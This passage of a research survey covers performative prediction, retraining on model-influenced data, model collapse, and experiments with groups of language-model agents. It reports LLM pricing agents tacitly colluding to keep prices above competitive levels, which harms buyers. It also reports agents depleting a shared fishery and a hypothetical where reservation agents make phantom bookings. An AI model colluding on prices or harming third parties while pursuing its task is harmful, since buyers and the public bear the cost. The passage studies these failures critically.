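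Even fewer games qualify as potential games when agents make sequences of decisions. Drivers may form a potential game on any given day but not over a year, if today's traffic determines which roads the city widens and the drivers disagree about which roads they want widened. The theorems also require the potential to exist after every possible deployment. A delivery fleet whose robots share one reward fails this requirement if its success leads the operator to start rewarding each robot for its own parcels.

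## Experiments that retrain models on data they influenced

In a simulation, the experimenter sets how sensitive the data are to the model and can raise that sensitivity until retraining fails. Language models allow a different kind of test, in which one model's output becomes the next model's training data.

### Loan applicants who adjust three features

Perdomo and colleagues built their credit-scoring simulation from 18,357 records in a public data set. About 45% of the records came from people who had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they held. The bank fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large parameters.

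Applicants wanted a low predicted risk, but changing a feature carried a penalty that grew with the square of the change. An applicant's best response was therefore to lower a feature by ε times the bank's weight on it. The changes did not affect who defaulted.

Perdomo and colleagues tried ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Full retraining converged within a few rounds at small values and diverged at large ones. Only 0.01 met the theorem's condition, ε < γ/β. The penalty set γ at 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the limit on ε was at most about 0.027. None of the four values met the stricter original bound for single gradient steps, but gradient steps also converged at the small values.

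The bound is therefore a poor warning of failure. A bank that relied on it would have expected trouble in every gradient-descent run, including the ones that converged, and couldn't have told which settings would fail.

One reason is that γ counts only the penalty and omits the curvature that the logistic loss adds on real data. The form of the reaction also matters, because every applicant lowers a given feature by the same amount, which leaves the differences between good and bad borrowers unchanged. If the model had an intercept (a constant added to every score) that was exempt from the penalty, retraining would only need to adjust that constant and would settle within two rounds at any ε. The penalty in the paper covers every parameter, so a large shift disturbs the other weights as well. The point at which this simulation breaks down therefore depends partly on whether the intercept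 is penalized, which is a modelling choice unrelated to borrowers.

In a smaller version with only two features, both open to gaming, retraining ended close to the optimal model when ε was low and oscillated when ε was high.

### Two ride-hailing firms in Boston

Narang and colleagues tested their theory of competing learners with data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Two simulated firms chose how far to move their prices from a nominal $10 at each of eleven locations. The ride records supplied only the base demand. The researchers assumed that a 50% price increase would cut demand by 75%, and that prices at one location don't affect demand at another. Each firm maximised its income from the price change, minus a penalty on large changes.

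The firms' joint score was 89.9% of the best achievable at the Nash equilibrium and 82.9% at the stable equilibrium. This reverses the result of the earlier invented example, where two firms did better by ignoring how demand responds to their prices. In that example, every customer one firm lost went to the other. Suppose instead that half of them stop riding, so firm 1's demand is 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ and firm 2's is 12 − 2p₂ + p₁. With the same penalty as before, the outcomes are:

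| Outcome | Price | Score per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 3 | 13.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 14 |
| Best joint price | 2.4 | 14.4 |

Firms that retrain overcharge because they overlook the customers who leave the market, while firms at the Nash equilibrium undercharge because each is still trying to win the other's customers. Which mistake costs more depends on how many customers leave. The Boston data can't show which one does, because the experimenters assumed how customers respond to prices.

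Narang and colleagues also studied a "completely myopic" firm, which sets its prices from base demand and, unlike a retraining firm, never accounts for changes in demand. A competitor that did model demand earned more against this firm than it would have at the Nash equilibrium, probably because the myopic firm's high prices drove customers to the competitor. When at least one firm accounted for its own effect on demand but not its rival's, both earned less than at the Nash equilibrium, because prices were too low at most locations.

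The objective behind these revenue figures multiplies demand by the price change alone, so losing a rider reduces a firm's calculated revenue by the surcharge but not by the $10 fare. Raising prices would look much less attractive if the fare were included.

### Neural networks and resubmitted applications

Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theorem for neural networks on the same credit data, but they modeled the applicants' reactions differently. When the bank rejects someone, the simulation replaces that person's gameable features with those of a randomly chosen record. The idea comes from social media, where people whose posts are blocked often reword them and try again.

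The probability of rejection is the network's predicted risk plus a fixed floor, and the experimenters scaled the predictions so that the sum never exceeds 1. The network had two layers and six hidden units. For a network, the theorem guarantees that retraining ends near the stable model if the contraction factor in the last column is below 1.

| Floor | Range of rejection probabilities | Contraction factor |
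|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10–100% | 18 |
| 0.4 | 40–100% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 70–100% | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 90–100% | 0.22 |

Retraining converged at floors of 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts, and also converged with 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. The theorem doesn't predict whether retraining converges at floors of 0.1 and 0.4, so no result there could contradict it.

The guarantee applies only at floors of about 0.67 or higher, where the bank rejects at least two thirds of applicants whatever the network predicts. At a floor of 0.9, most of the gameable features are random in every round. Convergence is a mild test there because the network can do little to change the data. The experiment still suggests what a stable model looks like. Shuffled features carry little information about default, so Mofakhami and colleagues expect the network to learn to rely on features that applicants can't easily change,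 such as income.

### What a simulated reaction can test

Both credit simulations start from the same records, and Mofakhami and colleagues adapted the original code, part of a simulation package called WhyNot. But the two simulations assume that applicants behave very differently. In one, all applicants make the same calculated adjustment, while in the other, rejected applicants copy a stranger. Neither assumption is based on observing borrowers. In both simulations, the bank's model has no effect on who repays, so the field's best-known experiments leave out its founding example, in which a higher interest rate causes defaults. Applicants also start from their original records in every round, so past models can't have a lasting effect.

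Such simulations can still show that a bound is loose, as the first one did. They can also compare algorithms on a problem whose best answer is known, and a single run that doesn't converge can refute a claim that retraining always converges. But they can't show how strongly real borrowers respond, because the experimenter chose ε and the rest of the distribution map.

A successful run is also weak evidence if the experimenter picked a problem that meets the theorem's conditions. In a second simulation, of rival election forecasters, Narang and colleagues used only parameters that satisfied their condition on the response terms. Learners that had to estimate their own effect on the data approached the Nash equilibrium about as fast as learners that knew that effect. The simulation couldn't show how often real forecasters would meet the condition.

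### Model collapse and the replies

In experiments with language models, the model writes the new training data itself, so experimenters don't have to invent how the data reacts to the model. They still decide how much human text to keep and whether new text replaces old text or adds to it.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when trained repeatedly on generated data. This deterioration became known as model collapse. As *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) summarises their findings, low-probability events vanish first, and the models converge towards high-probability sequences.

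Rare events can disappear from the training data by chance. Suppose an expression makes up one in 10,000 phrases, and a model writes 10,000 phrases for its successor. The expression has a 37% chance of not appearing. If that happens, a successor that exactly matches its training data will never use it, and neither will any later model. If 1,000 of the phrases in each new training set come from people instead, the lost expression has about a 10% chance of returning in each round.

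Replies to the collapse results appeared the same year. Bertrand and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the retraining loop, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026). In that paper, which is purely theoretical, Hardt explains this stability as one case of a more general result about retraining under strong feedback.

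### Stable signals under strong feedback

Hardt assumes that part of every outcome doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, for example, the time people spend on a video depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the predicted watch time. Let s be the part due to quality, the *stable signal*, and let b be the strength of the feedback. If the model predicts f, the average outcome is s + bf. With squared error and a penalty of c times the squared prediction, retraining gives

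fₜ₊₁ = (s + bfₜ)/(1 + c)

Each prediction is a constant plus a multiple of the last one (an affine recursion). The predictions converge to s/(1 + c − b) whenever b lies between −(1 + c) and 1 + c. This still holds if the model also changes which videos people come across, as long as none disappears from the data, because the best prediction for each video stays the same.

Suppose s is 0.1 times a video's quality and b is 0.9. Even without a penalty, retraining converges to predictions that equal the video's quality, although the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal. Convergence is slow because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

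If b is 3, retraining without a penalty diverges, although a stable model exists at −0.05 times quality. That model's predictions are exactly right, but it ranks the videos in reverse order of quality, because its low predictions for good videos reduce their watch time by more than their quality adds. A penalty of c = 6 makes retraining converge to 0.025 times quality. The resulting model ranks the videos in the right order, but its predictions are far too low, since the actual outcomes are 0.175 times quality. It is therefore less accurate than the stable model without a penalty, but its ranking is more useful.

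The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has a signal of 0.1 and feedback of 0.5, while another has a signal of 0.09 and feedback of 0.8. Without a penalty, their predictions converge to 0.2 and 0.45, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt analyzes such cases and notes that the stable predictions need not be proportional to the signal.

The recursion also lets a learner calculate the stable model after two rounds of retraining. In the earlier runaway example, where the outcome was 1 + 2θ, retraining from 0 produced 1 and then 3. The second change is twice the first, so b is 2. The stable signal is then 1, and the stable model is 1/(1 − 2) = −1. The learner could deploy that model directly, whereas further retraining would only move away from it. This works if the response is affine and stays constant. If outside conditions change between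 rounds, the learner can no longer infer b from the ratio of the changes.

### How much fresh text is enough

For language models, the stable signal is human-written text. Suppose each new training set contains 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model. If training reproduces the distribution of the training text exactly, the next model's distribution is also 10% the human distribution and 90% the current model's. The distance from the human distribution then shrinks by 10% a round, and less than 1% of it is left after 44 rounds. The fresh share can decline over time and the model still converges to the human distribution, as long as the shares of all future rounds add up to infinity, which they do if the share in round t is 1/t but not if it is 1/t².

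Keeping all old text makes this correction much slower. If the training pool only grows, and 10% of each addition is human text, Hardt shows that the distance after t rounds is roughly proportional to t to the power −0.1. Halving the distance then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed, while it takes only seven more rounds when each training set is new. Old data protects a model that started from good data, and it helped with the earlier self-defeating forecast, whose errors alternated in direction. But when a model started from bad data, a growing pool preserves its errors.

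Hardt's model can't produce collapse, because without fresh text each trained model exactly copies the previous one. Collapse requires errors that the theory leaves out, such as expressions missing from a finite sample or patterns the model fails to learn. If every round of training added the same error e, then with 10% fresh text the total error would level off at 10e. Fresh text therefore limits the damage, but only experiments can measure e.

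### Several models that share their output

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) retrained groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models for ten rounds. They divided a fixed set of about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia articles equally among identical copies of one model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled all the text the models had written and divided it equally again. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real held-out text.

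A single model did best at first, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The group of 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best with both OPT-125M and GPT-2. When Hodel and West ran OPT-125M for 20 rounds, the best group size was more than four. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, collapse was worse in groups of one or two. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text reduced collapse, but the number of models had a larger effect.

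These results differ from the earlier example, in which four learners converged but six diverged, because each learner added in that example increased the total influence on the outcome. Here the total amount of text is fixed, so each of 16 models writes a sixteenth of it.

It is less clear that diversity explains the improvement. Hodel and West calculate diversity from the number of models, not from how much their outputs differ. After the first round, all the models in a group train on random portions of the same pool. Each model in the group of 16 also sees only about 470 text sequences per round, compared with 7,500 for a single model, so it receives far fewer updates and may stay closer to the original pretrained model for that reason alone. Training a single model on a sixteenth of the data each round would help separate the two explanations.

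The loop also wasn't fully closed, because the models always continued passages of real Wikipedia text, and in each round the experimenters kept the version that did best on real validation text. Both choices probably slowed collapse in every group.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study models that each have their own source of real data and also train on one another's output. They note that earlier studies, mostly of two coupled models, had found that such exchange can speed up collapse or make models more alike. Their stability condition uses a matrix similar to the influence matrix of Mahrous and Di Pietro. Each entry is the share of a model's generated training data that comes from a particular supplier, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the model's retraining amplifies changes in that data. If the matrix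 has a spectral radius below 1, models that start close enough to a fixed point converge to it. The factor increases with the amount of generated data and with the gap between a model's own real data and its suppliers' output.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on a simple artificial distribution and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, but not on language models. The results agreed with the theory.

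They also prove that exchanging data tends to make the models more alike. For example, suppose a certain style makes up 20% of one model's real data and 80% of another's, and each model trains on equal amounts of its own real data and the other's output. If both reproduce their training data exactly, the style's share of their output converges to 40% for the first model and 60% for the second. With four times as much generated as real data, the shares converge to about 47% and 53%. Retraining is stable in both cases, but most of the difference between the models disappears even though each trains on its own real data in every round.

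## Experiments with groups of AI agents in shared environments

Agents that share a market, a road or a server affect one another with every action, whereas models that train on each other's text do so only when they retrain. In most experiments with language-model agents, the weights stay fixed, so the agents adapt only through the text they receive. The behaviour of some of these groups swings back and forth, while other groups settle into steady behaviour that harms the agents or the people who depend on them.

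### Two sellers that avoid a price war

The first experiments on this question used Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that such agents could learn to charge more than the competitive price without being told to cooperate or being able to communicate. The agents answered a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several periods. The method needs long and costly training, so many economists doubted that firms would use it.

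In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learners with language models, which can set prices without such training. Two agents competed for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself the period before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival also being a language model.

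If the product costs 1 to supply, the competitive price in this market (the Nash equilibrium of a single period) is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and GPT-4 agents charged more than 1.47 with both. Their average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 with a prompt stating that undercutting a rival sells more, and higher with a prompt that only repeated the importance of profit. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in 2026, using the second prompt, the average was 1.79.

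The agents' notes influenced the prices they set, much as a model's parameters determine its predictions in the theory. Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

A contraction test would not have detected the problem. If each seller simply chose the most profitable price against its rival's last price, starting from 1.92, both would charge 1.66, then 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, approaching 1.47. With the experiment's demand formula, a seller's best price always moves by less than its rival's price did, so the market passes the test and this process converges from any starting point. The agents settle at different prices because they also respond to how their rival has behaved in the past.

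That response keeps the high price stable. At 1.92 each seller earns 33.75 per period, and one that cut its price to 1.66 would earn about 41 until its rival reacted. If both charged 1.47 from then on, each would earn 22.3 per period. The cut is profitable only for a seller that values each period's profit at less than about 40% of the previous period's. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to lower prices for several periods after a rival's cut. The high price harms buyers, who pay more, and neither agent's objective includes their losses.

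### Which kinds of regret rule out high prices

Regret is more informative than contraction in this case. On the same data, a seller stuck at 1.92 would have earned about 7 more per period by always charging 1.66, and this regret never shrinks. An auditor who knew the demand formula could detect this regret. But Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a seller can pass such an audit while market prices stay high.

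In their simplest model, the cheaper of two sellers gets every sale, supplying the product costs nothing, and buyers will pay up to 1. Competition should push the price close to 0. Suppose seller 1 runs a no-regret algorithm, while seller 2 draws its price from a fixed lottery and ignores whatever seller 1 does. The following lottery, worked out for illustration, shows why prices stay high:

1. Seller 2 never charges less than 0.37. For any p between 0.37 and 1, it charges p or more with probability 0.37/p.
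2. If seller 1 charges p, it wins the sale with that probability, so it earns 0.37 on average at every such price. A tiny adjustment to the lottery makes a price just below 1 the best choice, and seller 1's algorithm learns to charge it.
3. Seller 2 now has the lower price 63% of the time, and it also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers pay 0.74.

The exact figure is 2/e, and numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues points to the same level. Neither seller threatens the other. Seller 1 has no regret, but seller 2 has high regret because it would have earned nearly 1 on the same data by always charging slightly less than seller 1. But seller 1 would then have learned to undercut seller 2, and both would have earned almost nothing.

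A stricter standard, having no swap regret, rules out high prices if both sellers meet it. Ordinary regret compares a seller's record with a single fixed price. Swap regret also considers replacing each price the seller charged with a different one, such as charging 0.79 whenever it chose 0.80. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that regulators can check from data whether a seller meets this standard. They would have to check every seller, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result still holds when seller 1 has no swap regret and seller 2 uses a fixed lottery.

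Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven standard learning algorithms against each other in a similar winner-takes-all market. After ten million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were near the competitive level. The worst exception was a pair of sellers using UCB, a rule that favours options it has not yet tried much. UCB's no-regret guarantee holds only when payoffs come from a fixed random source, but here each seller's payoffs depended on a competitor that was also learning.

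In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language-model sellers ended up at high or low prices depending on what information they received and how they set prices. Agents that saw the raw price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. When one agent of each kind competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, so prices never settled but stayed above cost.

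### How easily collusion breaks down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices persist when sellers differ. Their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and, unless stated otherwise, were told to value future profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
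| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the earlier examples with a common outcome, adding learners made retraining less stable. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller here also makes it harder for the agents to settle, but buyers benefit because the coordination that kept prices high fails. Adding a third seller raised prices, however, so a regulator can't predict whether prices will rise or fall from the number of sellers alone.

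Differences between sellers reduced the price increase in most of these tests. In real fuel markets, too, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. The exception among the tests was the pair of different-sized models, where the larger set a high price and the smaller followed. Fish and colleagues likewise found high prices when the two sellers had different prompts. They also found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits left the average price unchanged at 1.69. But Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents priced competitively against each other, so the wording of such instructions evidently affects prices.

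### Fifty commuters and an empty road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found a steady outcome that was bad for nearly every agent. They had 50 GPT-5.4-mini agents choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters using it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each agent saw its own routes and travel times for the last five days, and most groups also received a daily broadcast. They ran each version of the experiment ten times.

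| Daily broadcast | What the agents did | Typical travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | Swung less widely | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | Stayed near an even split | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | About 96% stayed on one road | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, the agents overshot in the same way as the commuters in the theory of routing games. The warning stopped the swings but left nearly everyone on one congested road. With 47 agents on that road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road travelled for 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching. The split is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it persisted in all ten groups when the runs continued to round 100. Agents avoided the emptier road because they expected everyone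 else to take it.

Ezaki and colleagues did not test the contraction condition, but their results indicate that it would have failed for both the tip, which worked well, and the warning, which did not. Most of a group's behaviour can be summarised by the share of agents that take the previous day's less crowded road. This share averaged 96% without a broadcast, 54% with the tip and 4% with the warning. Each time the less crowded road changes, that share moves to the other road, so the response jumps at an even split and lacks the finite sensitivity that the condition requires.

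Looking only at small disturbances would be even more misleading, because the jam would appear extremely stable. If a few more of the warned agents took the empty road, it would still be the emptier one, and almost everyone would avoid it again the next day.

Regret is a clear warning sign in both bad cases. An agent in the jam loses about 69 minutes a day compared with always taking the other road, and an agent that switches daily with the crowd loses about 35 minutes a day compared with staying on either road. Agents with a no-regret guarantee couldn't have remained in either state. Language models have no such guarantee, and these agents kept avoiding the empty road even though their own records showed the delays.

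More capable models don't reliably avoid the problem. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before choosing reduced the average travel time with the warning to 70–75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in the jam at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip. The warning also made Claude Haiku and Gemini agents avoid the recommended road more, but it added only about 3 to 5 minutes to their travel time.

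Twelve groups of 20 people kept splitting almost evenly between the roads, with trips of about 62 minutes, whether or not they received the warning. Some people habitually followed the tip and others went against it, so their choices roughly balanced. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 warned agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80.

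### Sixteen agents and two servers

The road experiment does not show how much of the harm comes from agents reacting alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a second experiment by the same group that isolates this effect. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on server A or server B before a deadline. In the decisive last round, nine jobs remained. Server A could complete six and server B could complete two. Server A had just recovered from a failure. The official status report still listed it as down, but every agent also saw a record of a job that it had just completed.

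A good split would have finished eight jobs. Four of the five models tested (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) sent almost every request to A, finishing about six jobs and leaving B idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs. Each agent had interpreted the evidence correctly, or at least defensibly, but an agent in the crowd at A had only a 67% chance of success, whereas it would have been certain to succeed at B.

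Agents that run the same model on the same prompt choose with the same probabilities. If their choices are independent, they finish the most jobs, 7.4 on average, when each chooses A with a probability of 74%. If all nine agents instead followed a single random draw that sent them to A 74% of the time and to B otherwise, each would choose A just as often, but together they would finish either six jobs or two, for an average of only 5.0.

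Ezaki and colleagues created almost exactly this contrast by adding a random number to each prompt, with no instruction to use it. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol sent about 74% of requests to A with shared numbers and 73% with different ones, but the number of jobs it finished rose from 5.1 to 7.3. Gemini's rose from 5.5 to 7.3. Haiku ignored the numbers and always chose A.

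A no-regret guarantee would not have helped with this decision, because it limits average loss over many rounds and the agents had only one. A contraction test did not apply either, because there was no retraining to assess. Whether crowding causes work to be lost also depends on the environment. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round to try again, Haiku still sent every request to A, but no work was lost.

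### When many agents share a base model

A simple formula shows how much correlation matters in a large group. If each pair of agents has errors with correlation r, then n agents are worth as many independent ones as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between forecasts from copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies cannot raise that number above 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Forecasts from different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

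*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. Buying agents from several suppliers therefore does less to avoid shared mistakes than one might expect.

These correlations are hard to interpret because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each agent, answering independently, gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.375, nearly as high as the figure for different models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess similarity between models can almost vanish when the analyst changes the baseline for independence. The server experiment avoids this problem because it measured completed jobs and compared different groupings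 of the same prompts.

The similarity between agents can also change. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that models have by default from similarity they adopt because the situation rewards it. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource of limited capacity. When capacity was scarce, mixing different models and letting agents learn from rewards each led to more overloads. Groups of agents therefore need to be tested as a whole, whether they share a base model or use different ones.

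### A marketplace that rewards speed

In many planned uses, agents negotiate with each other instead of choosing between roads or servers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with up to 100 agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses such as restaurants. The buying agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers measured success as the total value to customers minus what they paid.

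When the search tool supplied the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and by 4% with GPT-4o. The buyers also strongly favoured the first offer they received. Every model accepted it at least 60% of the time, and some always did, while third offers almost never succeeded.

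Neither test would detect this steady failure. The businesses did not learn from which offers had succeeded, so the market's sensitivity was zero and the contraction condition held trivially. If offers arrive in an order unrelated to their quality, a buyer that always takes the first one has no regret compared with always taking the second or third. The loss appears only when that buyer is compared with one that weighs the offers against each other.

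Bansal and colleagues warn that such buyers would lead businesses to invest in fast replies instead of better products. That would be a performative effect, but their experiment can't show it because they kept the market static. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

### A fishery that runs out

When a resource takes time to recover, past harvests affect how much is available later. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups of language-model agents harvest a shared resource that regrows. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups failed to preserve it.

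*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in the fishery version discuss rules after fishing, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. In the hardest setting, the fishery couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but they almost never passed them.

Ordinary regret would be a misleading measure here because it doesn't account for how past actions shaped the environment. If the stock of fish in each round is taken as given, an agent would always have done better by catching more. An algorithm that minimises this regret would therefore fish harder and speed up the collapse.

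### Sound agents, bad outcomes

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that failures like these follow from how developers build AI. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, opens with an imagined evening in San Francisco when competing reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. Tables stand empty while hundreds of people can't get one, even though each system does its job.

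The argument starts from the same feedback as performative prediction, with people, institutions and other algorithms all reacting to a deployed model. Trivedi and colleagues call a model *self-undermining* if the changes that improve its performance on past data reduce its performance in use:

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

J_train is the model's performance on historical data, and J_deploy is its performance after others have responded. In performative prediction terms, the response term is strong enough to reverse the direction given by the fixed-data term. The earlier runaway example, with an outcome of 1 + 2θ, meets this definition at θ = 0.

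Trivedi and colleagues prove that a model is self-undermining if others' adaptation hurts it and is strong enough. The proof is correct but gives little evidence of how often this happens, because its conditions assume most of the conclusion. The conditions also don't fit collusive pricing, which the paper cites as evidence, because a seller gains when its rival adapts by keeping prices high. The paper's notion of *equilibrium selection risk*, the welfare lost when a deployment moves a system from one equilibrium to a worse one, fits that case better.

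Trivedi and colleagues doubt that developers can solve this problem by training models to predict how others will react. They argue that a new system creates situations with no historical precedent, that people react to predictions about themselves, and that there are too many possible joint reactions to model. They add that even a perfect predictor would lack the legitimacy to steer everyone else. The warned commuters illustrate the point about prediction. Those agents caused the jam by trying to anticipate one another's reactions, because nearly all of them made the same wrong forecast.

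The paper's most practical proposal is to test models alongside other agents that adapt to them. The jam appeared within a few rounds in a group of 50 agents, and a fixed benchmark could not have revealed it.

### How far the simulations generalise

The strongest reason for caution is that the results depended on the experimenters' choices. Adding one sentence turned a nearly even split between two roads into a permanent jam. Changing the format of the price history moved sellers from high prices to competitive ones, and adding a fifth seller removed most of the price increase. In the earlier experiment with agents on a circle, a description that aligned one model could leave another unaligned, and Ezaki and colleagues found no single measure of an agent's responses that explained the outcome. These experiments show that the failures can happen, but not how often they would in real deployments,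 because nobody has a representative sample of those deployments, and Keppo and colleagues note that language-model pricing is too recent for large-scale public data.

Trivedi and colleagues respond to similar doubts by arguing that a technology may be too entrenched to change by the time a failure is undeniable. That is a reason to run such tests early, but it doesn't make any particular simulation more realistic.

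Bichler and colleagues found that language-model sellers earned more than standard algorithms that were still learning, which gives firms a reason to adopt language models. Firms would then tend to keep whichever set-up was most profitable, including one that kept prices high. By contrast, someone whose agent spends 95 minutes in traffic beside an empty road has good reason to replace it. Collusive pricing is therefore more likely than the traffic jam to persist outside the laboratory, even though it was fragile in the experiments.

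## What deployed systems show and how feedback is measured

Field studies measure how real pupils, searchers and firms respond, whereas in simulations the experimenter chooses the response. But field studies rarely follow a model through several rounds of retraining.

### A risk score in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System. It estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The department advised schools to help high-risk pupils first, so the high-risk forecasts were supposed to be self-defeating.

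Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether labelling pupils as high risk changed their graduation rates. Pupils got the label if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 0.755. Those just above and just below that cut-off are nearly alike apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would be an effect of the label. Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated effect of being labelled moderate risk instead of low risk was 2.2 points, and its interval also includes zero.

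*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites this study as showing a jump at the cut-off, which would break the assumption that data respond smoothly to the model. The estimate is too imprecise to establish a jump. Even if individual pupils' outcomes do jump at the cut-off, the statewide data can still respond smoothly. If every prediction fell by 0.01, about 900 more pupils would get the high-risk label, out of some 215,000 in the four years of data. At the estimated effect, about 45 more would graduate. A shift half as large would have about half the effect, so the total response is smooth. It would jump only if many pupils had almost the same prediction, as they all did in the earlier school example.

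Retraining could still add and remove the label in turn for some pupils, as it did in that example. Suppose the label does raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points. An accurate model would label pupils who would graduate 74% of the time without the label. With it, 78.8% of them would graduate, so the next model would remove the label.

In Wisconsin there was hardly time for this to happen, because the feedback loop for eighth-graders ran about once before the system ended in 2023. The 2020–21 model was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because later pupils hadn't finished high school. On that schedule, the first eighth-graders to receive scores, in 2013–14, entered the training data in 2018–19. The eighth-graders whom the 2018–19 model scored finished high school in 2023.

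The comparison at the cut-off isolates the effect of a label on pupils near it. It can't show which kind of help worked, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. It also can't show how the system affected pupils far from the cut-off. Measuring that requires comparing schools with and without a system. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial that did so in 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

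Comparing forecasts with outcomes would have been misleading. White pupils with a predicted graduation chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Most of this 45-point gap is probably model error rather than an effect of the schools' help, because it is several times the largest effect within the confidence interval at the cut-off.

### How far a search engine can steer clicks

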